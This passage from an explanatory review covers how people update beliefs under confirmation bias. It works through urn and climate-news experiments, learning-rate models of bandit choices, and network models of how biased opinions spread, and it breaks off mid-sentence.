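The comparison is easier when people state their beliefs as numbers. Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, asked people how much the climate would warm and then gave them good or bad news. Sunstein (2018) describes the study in detail in *How do People Really Think about Climate Change?* The 302 participants, all living in the United States, first answered questions about the Paris agreement, whether man-made climate change is occurring, and whether they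 were environmentalists. The researchers used the answers to classify them as weak, moderate or strong believers in man-made climate change. The participants then read that many scientists expected warming of up to 6°F, and gave their own estimates.

Half of the participants were then asked to assume that prominent scientists had reassessed the evidence and now expected only 1 to 5 degrees. The other half were asked to assume that the scientists now expected 7 to 11 degrees. Weak believers lowered their estimates by about one degree after the good news and did not change them after the bad news. Strong believers raised theirs by nearly two degrees after the bad news and lowered them by 0.9 after the good news. Moderate believers changed theirs by about 1.5 degrees in either direction.

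Less warming is good news for everybody, so wishful updating would make all three groups respond more to the lower range. But the strong believers responded more to the higher range, which fit their existing beliefs. The experiment therefore separates wishful updating from confirmation bias, which look identical in most data. Sunstein suggests that motives are still involved, because people who have worried about the climate for years may want to hear that they were right.

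The size of the asymmetry depends on how the participants interpreted the news. If we assume they treated it as an observation at the middle of the new range, 3 or 9 degrees, we can calculate each group's learning rate, which is the change in its estimate divided by the gap between the old estimate and the observation. Sunstein and colleagues also ran a version without the opening figure of 6 degrees, and the table assumes that the news in that version gave the same two ranges.

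| Group | Starting estimate | Learning rate, good news | Learning rate, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak believers | 3.6 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Moderate believers | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strong believers | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weak believers, no opening figure | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Moderate believers, no opening figure | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Strong believers, no opening figure | 5.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the version without the opening figure, the strong believers closed the same share of the gap between their estimate and the news whether the news was good or bad. They moved 2.3 degrees after bad news and 1.4 after good news, but they started at 5.3, so the bad news was further from their estimate. Good news moved the weak believers past the middle of the new range, which no weighting of a single observation can produce. People may instead have treated the news as a revision of what scientists think,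 by about three degrees up or down, and adjusted their own figure to match. On that reading, the strong believers did respond asymmetrically, adopting 77% of the upward revision and 47% of the downward one. The first version shows an asymmetry on either reading, but this one shows it only if people treated the news as a revision.

Sunstein offers another explanation that involves no bias. The participants stated a single number, but a belief about warming is a spread of probabilities, which may be lopsided. Suppose a strong believer thinks 6 degrees is the most likely value, is sure it won't be much lower, and thinks it could be a lot higher. Let the belief fall away from 6 like a bell curve with standard deviation 1 on the low side and 3 on the high side. If this person receives an observation of 9 with noise of standard deviation 3, the most likely value moves to 7.5. If the observation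 is 3, it moves only to 5.7. The updating is correct, yet five times as large in one direction as in the other. Sunstein and colleagues did not record how probable each person thought other values were, so their data cannot rule this out.

Their participants also responded to invented news, which they could trust as much or as little as they liked. Vivalt and Coville used a similar design with officials who read research results, and McDiarmid and colleagues used one with psychologists who learned the results of replications.

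### Weighing the prior and the evidence separately

Researchers can remove most of these uncertainties by giving people a prior and evidence of known accuracy, as in the poker-chip experiments. A common way to analyse the answers goes back to the economist David Grether. It starts from Bayes' rule for two hypotheses, in which each signal multiplies or divides the odds by a/(1 − a). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and each part of the sum can then have its own weight:

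log(new odds) = d·log(old odds) ± g·log(a/(1 − a))

Someone who updates correctly has d = 1 and g = 1. The researcher collects many stated beliefs and uses regression to estimate d and g. If g is below 1, the person shows conservatism. If d is below 1, they give the prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If d is above 1, they give the prior too much weight.

The table shows how these differ for someone who is 83% sure that an urn is mostly blue (odds of 5 to 1) and sees one ball from it. A mostly blue urn has five blue balls and three red ones, and a mostly red urn has three blue and five red, so a is 0.625.

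| Weights | After a blue ball | After a red ball |
|---|---|---|
| Correct updating (d = 1, g = 1) | 89% | 75% |
| Conservatism (g = 0.5) | 87% | 79% |
| Base-rate neglect (d = 0.8) | 86% | 68% |
| Prior counted too much (d = 1.2) | 92% | 81% |
| Only contrary evidence halved | 89% | 79% |

After one ball of each colour, a correct updater is back at 83%, but the person with d = 1.2 has become more confident, at 92%, even though the evidence was balanced.

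The last row has an extra parameter because it uses one g for blue balls and another for red ones. This lets the regression also detect wishful updating, if people prefer one of the urns.

### When only money is at stake

Barron ran this test in *Belief updating* with the urns just described. In London and Berlin, 222 participants each played five rounds. In each round they learned the probability that the urn was the mostly blue one, which ranged from one sixth to five sixths. They then saw five balls drawn from the urn, and stated their belief before the first ball and after each one. For some participants, the colour of the urn did not affect their earnings. The others earned £10 if the urn was mostly blue and 10p if it was mostly red, so every blue ball was good news for them.

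Participants also earned money for accuracy, under a rule with the same squared penalty as de Finetti's. This can distort their answers when the blue urn is worth £10 to them. A cautious participant may understate the chance of the blue urn to earn more for accuracy if the urn turns out to be red, just as a football fan might bet against their own team. Barron therefore had every participant state twenty probabilities that were known exactly, under the same payment rule, and used each participant's distortion of these to correct their other answers.

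The weights on good and bad news did not differ significantly from each other or from 1 in any group. Barron also compared, without a regression, people who had the same prior and had seen the same first ball but had different financial stakes in it. None of the 45 comparisons showed a significant difference. Nor were optimists and pessimists cancelling each other out in the average. People varied widely in how much weight they gave to evidence in general, but most gave about the same weight to blue and red balls.

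In an ordinary regression, the weight on the prior, d, was slightly below 1. But people state their beliefs with error, which lowers the estimate of d. Barron corrected for this by predicting each person's belief from the prior and the balls they had seen. After the correction, d was close to 1, and on average people showed neither base-rate neglect nor confirmation bias.

Barron's main analysis leaves out the people who often updated their beliefs in the wrong direction after seeing a ball, about 18% of participants, but the results for the full sample are similar. The £10 stake is small, though Barron reports that Coutts (2019) raised the stakes to $80 and found no difference.

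Other experiments have produced conflicting results. By Barron's count, three economic studies found that people respond more to good news, three found that they respond more to bad news, and five, including Barron's own, found no difference. Psychologists mostly report more response to good news, though Shah and colleagues (2016) dispute their methods. The subject of the news seems to matter, but not in any simple way. Eil and Rao (2011) told participants whether they ranked above or below other members of their group in looks, as rated by other people, and in intelligence, as measured by an IQ test. Participants gave good news more weight than bad news about their looks, but not about their intelligence.

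The urns also leave little for a biased person to misinterpret, because the color of a ball is obvious and everybody knows how often each urn yields a red one. Rabin and Schrag were concerned with ambiguous evidence, and the doubts about sources in the previous section require a source that might be faulty. Barron's result is good evidence that people do not distort clear evidence to suit a financial interest, but it is much weaker evidence about a patient with an unfamiliar monitor or a voter reading about the death penalty.

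### How far a signal confirms a belief about a proportion

The regression describes a choice between two hypotheses, with a single probability for each belief. *Belief Bias Identification* extends it to a proportion and to whole distributions. Participants in its experiment guessed the percentage of red balls in an urn drawn from 99 urns with different mixtures. They stated how likely they thought the possible percentages were, both before and after seeing balls from the urn. A belief about a proportion behaves like a count of successes and a count of failures, so each answer supplies two numbers instead of one. This makes it possible to estimate several biases together, including any tendency to react more to signals that confirm the prior.

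The model adjusts the counts of successes and failures using a score for how poorly a signal confirms the prior. A person whose prior is equivalent to 9 successes and 9 failures, and who sees 8 successes and 2 failures, should end with 17 and 11, an average of 0.607. The signal's score is about 0.5. If confirmation bias subtracts twice the score from each count, the person ends with 16 and 10, an average of 0.615. This person is less certain than they should be, but has moved slightly further toward the contrary evidence than they should have. In its basic form, the measure therefore reflects how much confidence people gain from a signal much more than how far their estimate moves. The model can also capture resistance to one side by letting the correction differ between successes and failures.

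In a simpler model, people appeared on average to read too much into signals and to neglect the prior. In a fuller model that estimated several biases together, people on average still neglected the prior but did not read too much into signals or show confirmation bias. Individuals differed a good deal, and the most common bias was the hot-hand fallacy, which means reading too much into a streak. By the time a streak ends, it often agrees with what the person already thinks, so an experimenter who ignores streaks could easily mistake the hot-hand fallacy for confirmation bias.

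### Learning from one's own choices

Other studies infer beliefs from what people do. In a bandit task, named after the slot machine, a participant repeatedly chooses between two options. Each gives 1 point with a fixed probability p, which the participant has to discover, and nothing otherwise. Researchers assume a rule for how the participant's estimates of p change and fit it to the choices, without asking for the estimates themselves.

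In the usual rule, the estimate m of the chosen option moves after each payoff R by some share of the surprise, R − m. The share is α⁺ if the payoff is better than expected, because this confirms the choice, and α⁻ if it is worse:

new m = m + α⁺(R − m) if R > m

new m = m + α⁻(R − m) if R < m

With α⁺ = 0.3, α⁻ = 0.1 and an estimate of 0.5, a payoff of 1 raises the estimate to 0.65, and a payoff of 0 lowers it only to 0.45.

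We can find where such estimates end up by balancing the two movements. A payoff of 1 comes with probability p and raises the estimate by α⁺(1 − m). A payoff of 0 comes with probability 1 − p and lowers it by α⁻m. The estimate stops drifting when these cancel on average:

p·α⁺(1 − m) = (1 − p)·α⁻·m

Solving for m gives the resting estimate:

m = α⁺p/(α⁺p + α⁻(1 − p))

For p = 0.5 and the rates above, this is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75, so the person believes that an option pays three quarters of the time when it pays half the time. The rule multiplies the true odds of a payoff by α⁺/α⁻, which is 3 here. The resting estimate is also an expectile of the payoffs, like the resting estimate of a person who discounts high readings by a constant ratio.

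Some experiments also show people what the option they rejected would have paid. A high payoff from that option suggests that they chose wrongly, so a person with confirmation bias learns from it at the lower rate, and from a low payoff at the higher rate. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, distinguishes confirmation bias from positivity bias, which concerns only the chosen option and means learning more from its good payoffs than from its bad ones. The table gives resting estimates for both options, with learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1.

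| True probability of a payoff | Estimate if always chosen | Estimate if never chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

When two options both pay half the time, a person who has settled on one values it much more highly than the other. A person who has settled on an option that pays 25% of the time values it at 0.50, the same as an unchosen option that pays 75% of the time. Early luck can therefore lead someone to stay with a worse option even though they see all the payoffs of the better one.

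These learners never become certain, unlike the people who discount blood pressure readings. Their learning rates stay constant, so every payoff keeps moving the estimate. In the 0.75 example, the estimate fluctuates around its resting value with a standard deviation of about 0.13.

### Bias or habit

Researchers have fitted this rule to the choices of adults, adolescents, rodents and macaques, and have repeatedly found α⁺ to be larger than α⁻. They disagree about how to interpret the fitted values.

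Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, point to habit. Some people tend to repeat a choice whatever it paid. To represent this, a model can keep a trace C for each option, which moves toward 1 whenever the person chooses the option and toward 0 whenever they choose the other. The choice between A and B then depends on both the estimates and the traces:

log(odds of choosing A) = w₁(m_A − m_B) + w₂(C_A − C_B)

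Suppose w₁ is 3. A biased learner with estimates of 0.75 and 0.25 chooses A 82% of the time. An unbiased learner who thinks the options equally good but has traces of 1 and 0, with w₂ = 1.5, also chooses A 82% of the time. Over many choices, the two learners respond differently to payoffs, so fitting a model with both mechanisms should distinguish them, and earlier researchers had assumed that it could.

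Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested this assumption on data from ten published experiments, in which people made between 96 and 720 choices each. They first fitted each participant's choices with a model that included a habit but only one learning rate. They used the fitted values to simulate learners with no bias, then fitted the combined model to the simulated choices. The fitted α⁺ and α⁻ differed significantly in nine of the ten experiments, even though the simulated learners had only one learning rate.

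The false bias comes partly from the usual fitting method, which starts by assuming that the weight on habit is probably close to zero. It therefore underestimates the habit and attributes the remaining repetition to the learning rates. Dropping that assumption reduces the false bias but does not remove it, because the estimates are reliable only for very large samples. In a simulation of one common design, the false bias remained significant until each person had made about 7,000 choices, while most of the experiments had a few hundred. The error is also larger for people who tend to repeat choices than for those who tend to alternate, so a group that on average prefers to alternate can still seem to have confirmation bias.

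They solve this by comparing the difference between the rates in the real data with the difference in simulated learners, instead of with zero. For each experiment, they calculated the difference that fitting the model would produce if everyone had only a habit, then tested whether the real difference was larger. The table counts the experiments with a significant bias, measured either as α⁺ − α⁻ or as that difference divided by the sum of the two rates.

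| Analysis | Difference in rates | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learning rates, no habit | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Both, with the usual fitting | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Both, compared with simulated habit | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Across all ten experiments combined, the bias remains significant on both measures, and the rates differ by about 0.1 on average. So habit explains much of what earlier researchers called bias, but not all of it. For a person whose rates are 0.3 and 0.2, the resting estimate of a 50% option would be 0.6, a smaller error than in the example above but still substantial.

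Vidal-Perez and colleagues also looked for signs of bias that can be detected without a model, and found that habit produces most of them too. Biased learners and learners who repeat choices out of habit both develop a strong preference between two identical options, and both are slow to switch when the better option becomes the worse one. They propose a new task to separate bias from habit. It has four options with normally distributed payoffs. Two average 2 points and two average 1, and each pair has one option with a standard deviation of 1 and one with 0.5. Participants first learn about the options by choosing between one that averages 2 points and one that averages 1, seeing both payoffs each time. They will mostly choose the better one. Then they choose between options with the same average and see no payoffs.

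Since the lasting bias is a multiple of the noise, a biased learner should misjudge noisier options more. If α⁺ is twice α⁻ and both are small, the estimates of the two good options settle at about 2.28 for the noisier one and 2.14 for the steadier one. The estimates of the two poor options, which the person mostly rejected, settle at about 0.72 for the noisier one and 0.86 for the steadier one. A biased learner will therefore prefer the noisy option of the good pair and the steady option of the poor pair. Habit would produce no preference in either pair, and a taste for risk would favor the noisy option in both.

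### A correct updater who looks biased

Godara raises a different objection, which applies even to people without habits. The usual rule keeps the learning rates constant, but a correct updater's learning rate falls as payoffs accumulate. If the prior treats every payoff probability as equally likely, the estimate is (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), as in the disease example. The first payoff therefore moves the estimate by a third of the surprise, the second by a quarter, and a payoff after t earlier ones by 1/(t + 3). The rate is the same for good and bad payoffs. Yet when Godara simulated such learners and fitted the usual rule to their choices, the fit showed both positivity bias and confirmation bias.

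A correct updater and a biased learner both rarely change their minds. Consider two options that each pay half the time, with both payoffs on display. Chance will usually make one look better. Suppose that after 24 trials one option has paid on three more trials than the other. A correct updater puts the gap between them at 3/26, or about 0.12, and each further payoff moves an estimate by less than 4% of the difference between the payoff and the estimate. The correct updater will switch preference only after four trials in a row in which the favourite pays nothing and the other option pays. A biased learner with estimates of 0.75 and 0.25, and rates of 0.3 for confirming evidence and 0.1 for disconfirming evidence, also needs four. An unbiased learner with a constant rate of 0.3 typically has a gap of about 0.3 between the options, and one such trial is enough to reverse it.

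The usual rule cannot represent a falling learning rate, so it can fit the choices of a person who seldom switches only by making α⁺ larger than α⁻.

Godara also compared the models on data from one of the ten experiments, in which 20 people saw both payoffs. The rule with separate learning rates reproduced the choices more closely than correct updating, but it has more adjustable parameters. On a score that penalises each extra parameter, where lower is better, correct updating averaged 22.1, a rule with two learning rates 23.3, and a rule with one constant rate 24.6. These gaps are small compared with the variation between participants, whose scores had standard deviations of about 12. Godara does not conclude that people update correctly, and thinks a mixture of some bias and falling learning rates may describe them best.

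This objection also applies to the bias that remained after the test for habit. The simulated learners in that test had a habit and a single constant learning rate. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list falling learning rates among the other things that could look like bias but did not simulate them, so part of the remaining difference of 0.1 may come from people sensibly giving less weight to each new payoff as they learn more.

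Godara suggests using a new option to tell the two kinds of learner apart, since they switch equally rarely but hold different estimates. Suppose someone has settled on an option that pays half the time. The experimenter trains them separately on a third option that pays 60% of the time, then lets them choose between the two. A correct updater thinks the old option pays about 0.5 and takes the new one, while a biased learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 thinks the old option pays about 0.75 and keeps it.

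## How biased beliefs spread from person to person

Someone could in principle measure the noise in the blood pressure readings, coloured balls and payoffs in the earlier sections. Much of what people believe comes from other people's opinions, which are harder to weigh because an opinion may rest on good evidence, no evidence, or evidence the listener has already counted.

### Hearing one opinion

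Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, model a listener who hears a speaker's opinion, expressed as a probability for each possible outcome. They reject Bayes' rule for updating the listener's opinion for two reasons. A listener who applied it repeatedly to the same opinion would become certain, when we would expect them to end up agreeing with the speaker. The listener would also change their opinion after hearing one identical to their own.

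Neither objection is decisive. A correct updater would count a repeated opinion only once. If a patient and a friend start at even odds and separate evidence makes each of them 70% sure that the patient has high blood pressure, the patient should become 84% sure after hearing the friend's opinion. Staying at 70% is right only if the friend knows nothing that the patient doesn't, which is what Allahverdyan and Galstyan assume about the speaker.

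They then set conditions for a better rule. Before rescaling, the new probability of an outcome should depend only on the two people's probabilities for that outcome. An outcome that the listener considers impossible should stay impossible. The listener's opinion should not change if the two opinions are identical, or if they have no outcome in common. These last two conditions come from experiments in which people responded little to views very close to or very far from their own. The result should also be the same whether people state their opinions as fractions or percentages.

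Their rule has two steps. Let p be the listener's probability for an outcome and h the probability they hear from the speaker. The listener first averages the two:

average = ε·p + (1 − ε)·h

The weight ε is lower when the speaker is more credible. The listener then pulls the average back toward their original opinion, p, by taking the square root of p × average for each outcome and rescaling the results to sum to one. This step represents people's tendency to discount the parts of advice that differ most from their own view.

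The square root comes partly from a mathematical requirement. Allahverdyan and Galstyan require that if the listener also receives ordinary evidence, projecting before or after updating on it should give the same result. Only a weighted geometric mean satisfies this, and they choose equal weights for simplicity, which gives the square root. The averaging step does not meet this requirement, and they admit they have no strong reason for averaging first, although the opposite order gives similar results.

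Suppose a patient is 50% sure that their pressure is high, and a friend is certain that it is normal. Averaging their beliefs with ε = 0.5 gives 25% for high and 75% for normal. The square roots of 0.5 × 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.75 are 0.354 and 0.612, which rescale to 36.6% and 63.4%. The patient's belief in high pressure therefore falls by 13.4 percentage points, about half the 25 points it would have fallen with averaging alone.

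The rule also works for beliefs about a quantity. In the table, the patient's belief is a bell curve centred on 120 mm Hg with a standard deviation of 5, the friend's belief has the same width, and ε is 0.5. The second row shows how far the patient's most probable value moves. The third row shows how far it would move for a correct updater who knows that the friend's belief rests on separate evidence.

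| Friend's estimate | 120 | 125 | 127 | 130 | 135 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, then project | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Correct updating on separate evidence | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

A friend's opinion has little effect if it is close to the patient's, because the average barely differs from what the patient already thinks. It also has little effect if it is far away, because the projection multiplies by the probability the patient gave to the friend's values, which is almost zero. The most persuasive opinion is about 7 mm Hg from the patient's. The patient's belief also changes shape, and if we measure the change in the whole curve, the most persuasive opinion is usually two to three of the patient's standard deviations away.

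If the friend is much surer than the patient, the patient's belief can end up with two peaks. After hearing from a friend who estimates the pressure at 130 with a standard deviation of 1.6, a patient with ε = 0.35 thinks the pressure is probably near 120 or 129, and less likely to be in between. Allahverdyan and Galstyan interpret this as cognitive dissonance, which means holding two conflicting beliefs.

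### Order, repetition and backfire

Suppose the patient, whose belief that the pressure is high has fallen to 36.6%, then meets a second friend who is certain that it is high. The average is now 68.3%, and projecting it gives 52.7%. Although the two friends were equally sure and equally credible, the patient ends up leaning toward the view of the one who spoke last. Allahverdyan and Galstyan find this for every ε below 1 when the two speakers mirror each other.

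The averaging causes this recency effect, because it always favours the latest speaker. People usually expect confirmation bias to cause primacy instead, as it does in the models of Rabin and Schrag and of Fryer and colleagues. Without the projection, the patient would have gone from 50% to 25% and then to 62.5%, so the projection reduces the recency effect but does not reverse it. In experiments, recency is common when researchers measure opinions soon after the last message, and it often turns into primacy after a delay. Allahverdyan and Galstyan accept that their rule cannot reproduce that change because it has no long-term memory.

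Under this rule, a speaker who keeps repeating an opinion eventually brings the listener to full agreement without any evidence, unless the listener considers some outcome strictly impossible. The listener's bias only delays this. For example, suppose a patient is 98% sure that their pressure is normal and gives 1% each to low and high. A friend who is 98% sure that it is high, and gives 1% each to the other two, keeps repeating this opinion. With ε = 0.5, the patient's belief in normal pressure falls from 98% to 90%, 73%, 56% and 42% over the first four hearings, and continues toward the friend's 1%. The third hearing moves the patient furthest, because by then the two opinions overlap more.

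Allahverdyan and Galstyan let ε exceed 1 when the listener actively distrusts the speaker. The speaker's opinion then has a negative weight, and the listener moves away from it. They call this the boomerang effect. The rule needs absolute values here because the average can become negative. With ε = 1.5, a friend who is certain the pressure is normal raises the patient's belief in high pressure from 50% to 63%.

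Primacy can appear in this range. With two certain speakers and a patient at 50%, it begins when ε exceeds 1 + √2, or about 2.4. The article's text gives 2 + √2, but its formula gives the lower figure. With bell-curve beliefs, one of the article's examples shows primacy at ε = 1.5. Real listeners may not often be in this range, since Guess and Coppock found no backlash on gun control or capital punishment.

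### A group with no outside evidence

In that rule, the speaker's opinion never changes, but in a group, people both listen and speak, so a speaker's opinion can change. *A collective opinion formation model under Bayesian updating and confirmation bias*, by Ryosuke Nishi and Naoki Masuda, models such a group, in which people have Rabin and Schrag's bias and learn only from one another.

The two hypotheses are equally attractive, and neither is true. At each step, the simulation picks a listener and a speaker at random. The speaker gives a signal for "high" or "normal", which matches the speaker's opinion with probability a. An unsure speaker picks each opinion with probability equal to their belief in it. The listener then updates as in Rabin and Schrag's model, misreading a contrary signal with probability q. Everyone starts with 50% belief in each hypothesis, and the simulation stops when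 every person is practically certain.

Without bias, the group always agrees. In 1,000 simulations with 100 people and a = 0.99, everyone became certain of the same hypothesis, even though nobody had any evidence. That hypothesis was "high" in about half of the simulations. Chance gave one side a slight majority, and people then treated each repetition of the majority's view as new information.

With bias, the group can stay divided for good. Rabin and Schrag's lone individual can stay wrong forever when q is above 1 − 1/(2a), and the same reasoning works here with a different probability in place of a. If c is the probability that the next signal contradicts a person's view, the person can hold on to that view indefinitely when

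q > 1 − 1/(2c)

When two people are certain of opposite views, each hears the other contradict them with probability a. The threshold is then the same as for a lone individual. Nishi and Masuda derive this result, and their simulations confirm it.

In a large group, people also hear from those who agree with them, so c is lower. If everyone is certain and a minority makes up a share s of the group, a member of the minority hears contradiction with probability (1 − s)a + s(1 − a). The table gives the bias the minority needs to survive when a = 0.99.

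| Share of the group in the minority | Chance of hearing contradiction | Bias q needed to survive |
|---|---|---|
| One person in a very large group | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | any above 0 |

This calculation accounts for most of the simulation results. When one person starts out sure of one hypothesis and everyone else is sure of the other, lasting disagreement requires a q of about 0.5 in a group of any size. When the group starts evenly divided, a weaker bias is enough, and the threshold falls quickly as the group grows because chance is less likely to tip a large group to one side. When everyone starts undecided, the threshold falls steeply up to about ten people and slowly beyond a hundred. Nishi and Masuda's results suggest that the threshold does not reach zero even in very large groups, so a very weak bias would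 still allow agreement.

A weak bias preserves only divisions that are close to even. A moderate bias can also preserve small minorities. With a very strong bias, the divisions are nearly even again, but for a different reason: both opinions are equally common at the start, and at q = 1 each person keeps the first one they hear.

Most real groups have some outside evidence. Fernandes (2018), in *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, adds a series of ambiguous public signals to conversations between friends. At most two kinds of opinion form, and both are biased, though one is closer to the truth.

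### A biased minority in a network

In *When facts fail*, Sikder, Smith and colleagues (2018) study what happens when only some people are biased. In their model, each person starts with one signal about a true statement, such as that the climate is warming. The signal is correct with probability a. In every round, everyone passes all their signals to their k neighbours and keeps the signals they receive. Each person believes the statement if more than half of their signals support it.

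The signals multiply quickly. With four neighbours, a person holds 3,125 signals after five rounds, most of them copies, but treats each as independent. What matters for their belief is the share x that supports the truth. For an unbiased person, the new share is a plain average:

new x = (own x + sum of neighbours' x) / (k + 1)

A fraction f of the people are biased. When one of them receives a signal against their current view, they reject it with probability q and replace it with a signal that fits, which they also pass on. On average, a biased person who believes the statement follows the rule

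new x = (own x + (1 − q)·sum of neighbours' x + q·k) / (k + 1)

A biased person who disbelieves it follows the same rule without the last term, q·k. Suppose four neighbours each have a share of 0.5. An unbiased person at 0.6 moves to 0.52. With q = 0.5, a biased believer at 0.6 moves to 0.72, and a biased disbeliever at 0.4 moves to 0.28. Each biased person acts as if they had one extra source that always agreed with them. Enough contrary signals can still change their mind, after which the extra source supports their new view, so they are not stubborn in the strict sense.

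If nobody is biased, everyone ends with the same x, which is the average of the original signals. With 1,000 people and a = 0.55, the chance that this average favours the false statement is less than one in a thousand. If some people are biased, the original signals eventually affect the outcome only through their effect on the biased people's views, because in each round some of the weight shifts from the neighbours to the extra sources and none returns. The unbiased people's average x ends up equal to the share of biased people who believe the statement.

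A small number of biased people can therefore determine what everyone else believes. If 50 of the 1,000 people are biased and q is close to 1, each biased person keeps the view suggested by their first signal. The long-run balance of signals then depends on those 50 first signals instead of 1,000, and the chance that it favours the false statement rises to about 24%. If all 1,000 are biased, the chance falls back below one in a thousand, because the balance again reflects everyone's first signal.

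Weaker bias leads to a different problem. Let y be the share of the biased people who believe the statement. The biased disbelievers end with a share of (1 − q)y, and they keep their view only if this is below one half. The believers need (1 − q)y + q to be above one half. Both camps therefore survive when

(1 − 2q)/(2(1 − q)) < y < 1/(2(1 − q))

For q = 0.2, this range is 37.5% to 62.5%. If y starts outside it, people in the smaller camp begin to convert, and each convert adds to the pressure on the rest until only one kind of signal remains in circulation. (The preprint swaps the conditions for the two outcomes.) For q above 0.5, both camps always survive. The lower limit equals the smallest surviving minority in Nishi and Masuda's model for a large group when a is 1, because people here pass on the signals they hold without error.

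Connections between people work against the bias. Unbiased people do not all end with the average x. Their shares vary around it with a variance of approximately

f·q²·x(1 − x)/k

The table shows how many unbiased people end up believing the false statement when 55% of the signals in circulation support the true one and q is 0.6.

| Share of biased people | 6 neighbours | 12 neighbours | 24 neighbours |
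|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 26% | 18% | 10% |

Four times as many biased people cause no more division if everyone also has four times as many neighbours. The formula does not include population size, so the division persists in very large societies. It comes partly from echo chambers, which Sikder and colleagues define as connected groups of unbiased people whose neighbours outside the group are all biased. If those biased neighbours all disbelieve the statement, the people inside end with a share of about 0.35, compared with 0.55 for the population as a whole.

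Sikder and colleagues also find that unbiased people are most accurate when an intermediate fraction of the population is biased. With too few biased people, the outcome depends on a handful of first signals, and with too many, individuals differ widely. For 1,000 people with eight neighbours each, a = 0.55 and q = 1, a rough calculation from their formulas gives a best fraction of about 9%, at which 75% of unbiased people are right on average. With 1% or almost 100% biased, just over 60% are right. With no bias, 99.9% are right, so in this model more bias can improve accuracy only in a society that already has some.

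Sikder and colleagues ran a first test of the trade-off with survey data on climate beliefs in American counties. They used how often people discussed the climate with friends and family as a proxy for k, and broadband access, after controlling for discussion, as a proxy for f. As predicted, more people accepted that warming is happening where discussion was common, and fewer did where broadband access was common. The analysis also adjusted for income, age and education, and it accounted for 65% of the variation between counties. This is weak support for the mechanism, because broadband access is a very indirect measure of how many people reject uncongenial evidence, and other theories lead to the same two predictions. Sikder and colleagues call the analysis an initial exploration.

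### Opponents who push people away

Without the bias, Sikder and colleagues' model reduces to an older one by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly average their own opinion with their neighbours' and always reach consensus. In the BEBA model, introduced in *Opinion dynamics with backfire effect and biased assimilation* (Chen, Tsaparas and colleagues, 2021), the weights in that average depend on how much two people agree.

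An opinion y is a number from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral. The weight that person i gives to neighbour j is

weight = 1 + β·yᵢ·yⱼ

The entrenchment parameter β is zero for an unbiased person. A biased person gives extra weight to a neighbour whose opinion is on the same side as their own, and less weight to one on the opposite side. If β·yᵢ·yⱼ falls below −1, the weight is negative and the person moves away from the neighbour's opinion. The table shows the new opinion of a person who starts at 0.5, has one neighbour, and gives their own opinion a weight of 1.

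| Neighbour's opinion | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, β = 0 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Entrenched, β = 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1 |

A mild opponent persuades the entrenched person more than a strong one does, and an extreme opponent drives them to the opposite extreme. The model limits opinions to between −1 and 1. A neighbour with an identical opinion has no effect, as under Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule. In an earlier model by Dandekar and colleagues, such neighbours do have an effect, as though agreement were further evidence. On that model's scale from 0 to 1, a person at 0.25 with four neighbours at 0.25 moves to 0.14.

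Suppose the neighbour is a newspaper whose opinion stays at −0.8. With β = 3, the weight changes sign when the person's opinion is 1/(3 × 0.8), or about 0.42. Anyone who starts below that eventually adopts the newspaper's view, and anyone who starts above it ends at 1. A first opinion can therefore have a permanent effect, as in Rabin and Schrag's model.

Chen and colleagues prove two results for any connected network in which everyone has the same β and nobody starts exactly neutral. If β is less than 1 divided by the square of the strongest starting opinion, all weights stay positive and the group reaches consensus. If β is more than 1 divided by the square of the weakest starting opinion, every opposing pair repels, and people end at the two extremes. For example, if starting opinions on both sides range in strength from 0.4 to 0.8, consensus is certain when β is below 1.56, and a split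 at the extremes is certain when β is above 6.25.

Between those limits, whether opinions split depends on the network. Chen and colleagues assigned 10,000 sets of random opinions to the members of a karate club, a well-known friendship network, and recorded the smallest β that produced a split. It was usually below 5 and never above 7, although the theorem guarantees a split only once β reaches about 10,000. In artificial networks, more random links made a split harder to produce.

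The model's weakness is its central assumption of backfire, meaning that people are repelled by the views of those who strongly disagree with them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for backfire is disputed. The model also uses one parameter for two habits, so a person who gives agreeable neighbours much more weight must also be repelled by strong opponents. The experimental evidence for the extra weight is far better than the evidence for backfire. Chen and colleagues suggest separate parameters as future work.

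### Several topics at once

People's opinions on different subjects tend to be related, and a newspaper that someone trusts on one subject may influence them on another. *Multidimensional Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Abedinzadeh and Akyol, 2026) models this. Each person has an opinion from 0 to 1 on each of several topics, and an innate opinion on each that never changes. In every round, their new opinion on a topic is a weighted average of their innate opinion, their friends' current opinions (which can include opinions on other topics) and the positions of outside sources.

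The bias applies only to the outside sources. A source's weight declines smoothly as its positions get further from the person's own opinions. In many older models, people instead listen fully to any source within a cut-off distance and ignore the rest. In one of Abedinzadeh and Akyol's examples, a cut-off of intermediate size makes a person's opinions cycle forever, while with a smooth decline they always settle.

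They prove that everyone's opinions settle at the same final values, whatever opinions people express at first, if the following quantity is below 1 for every person and topic:

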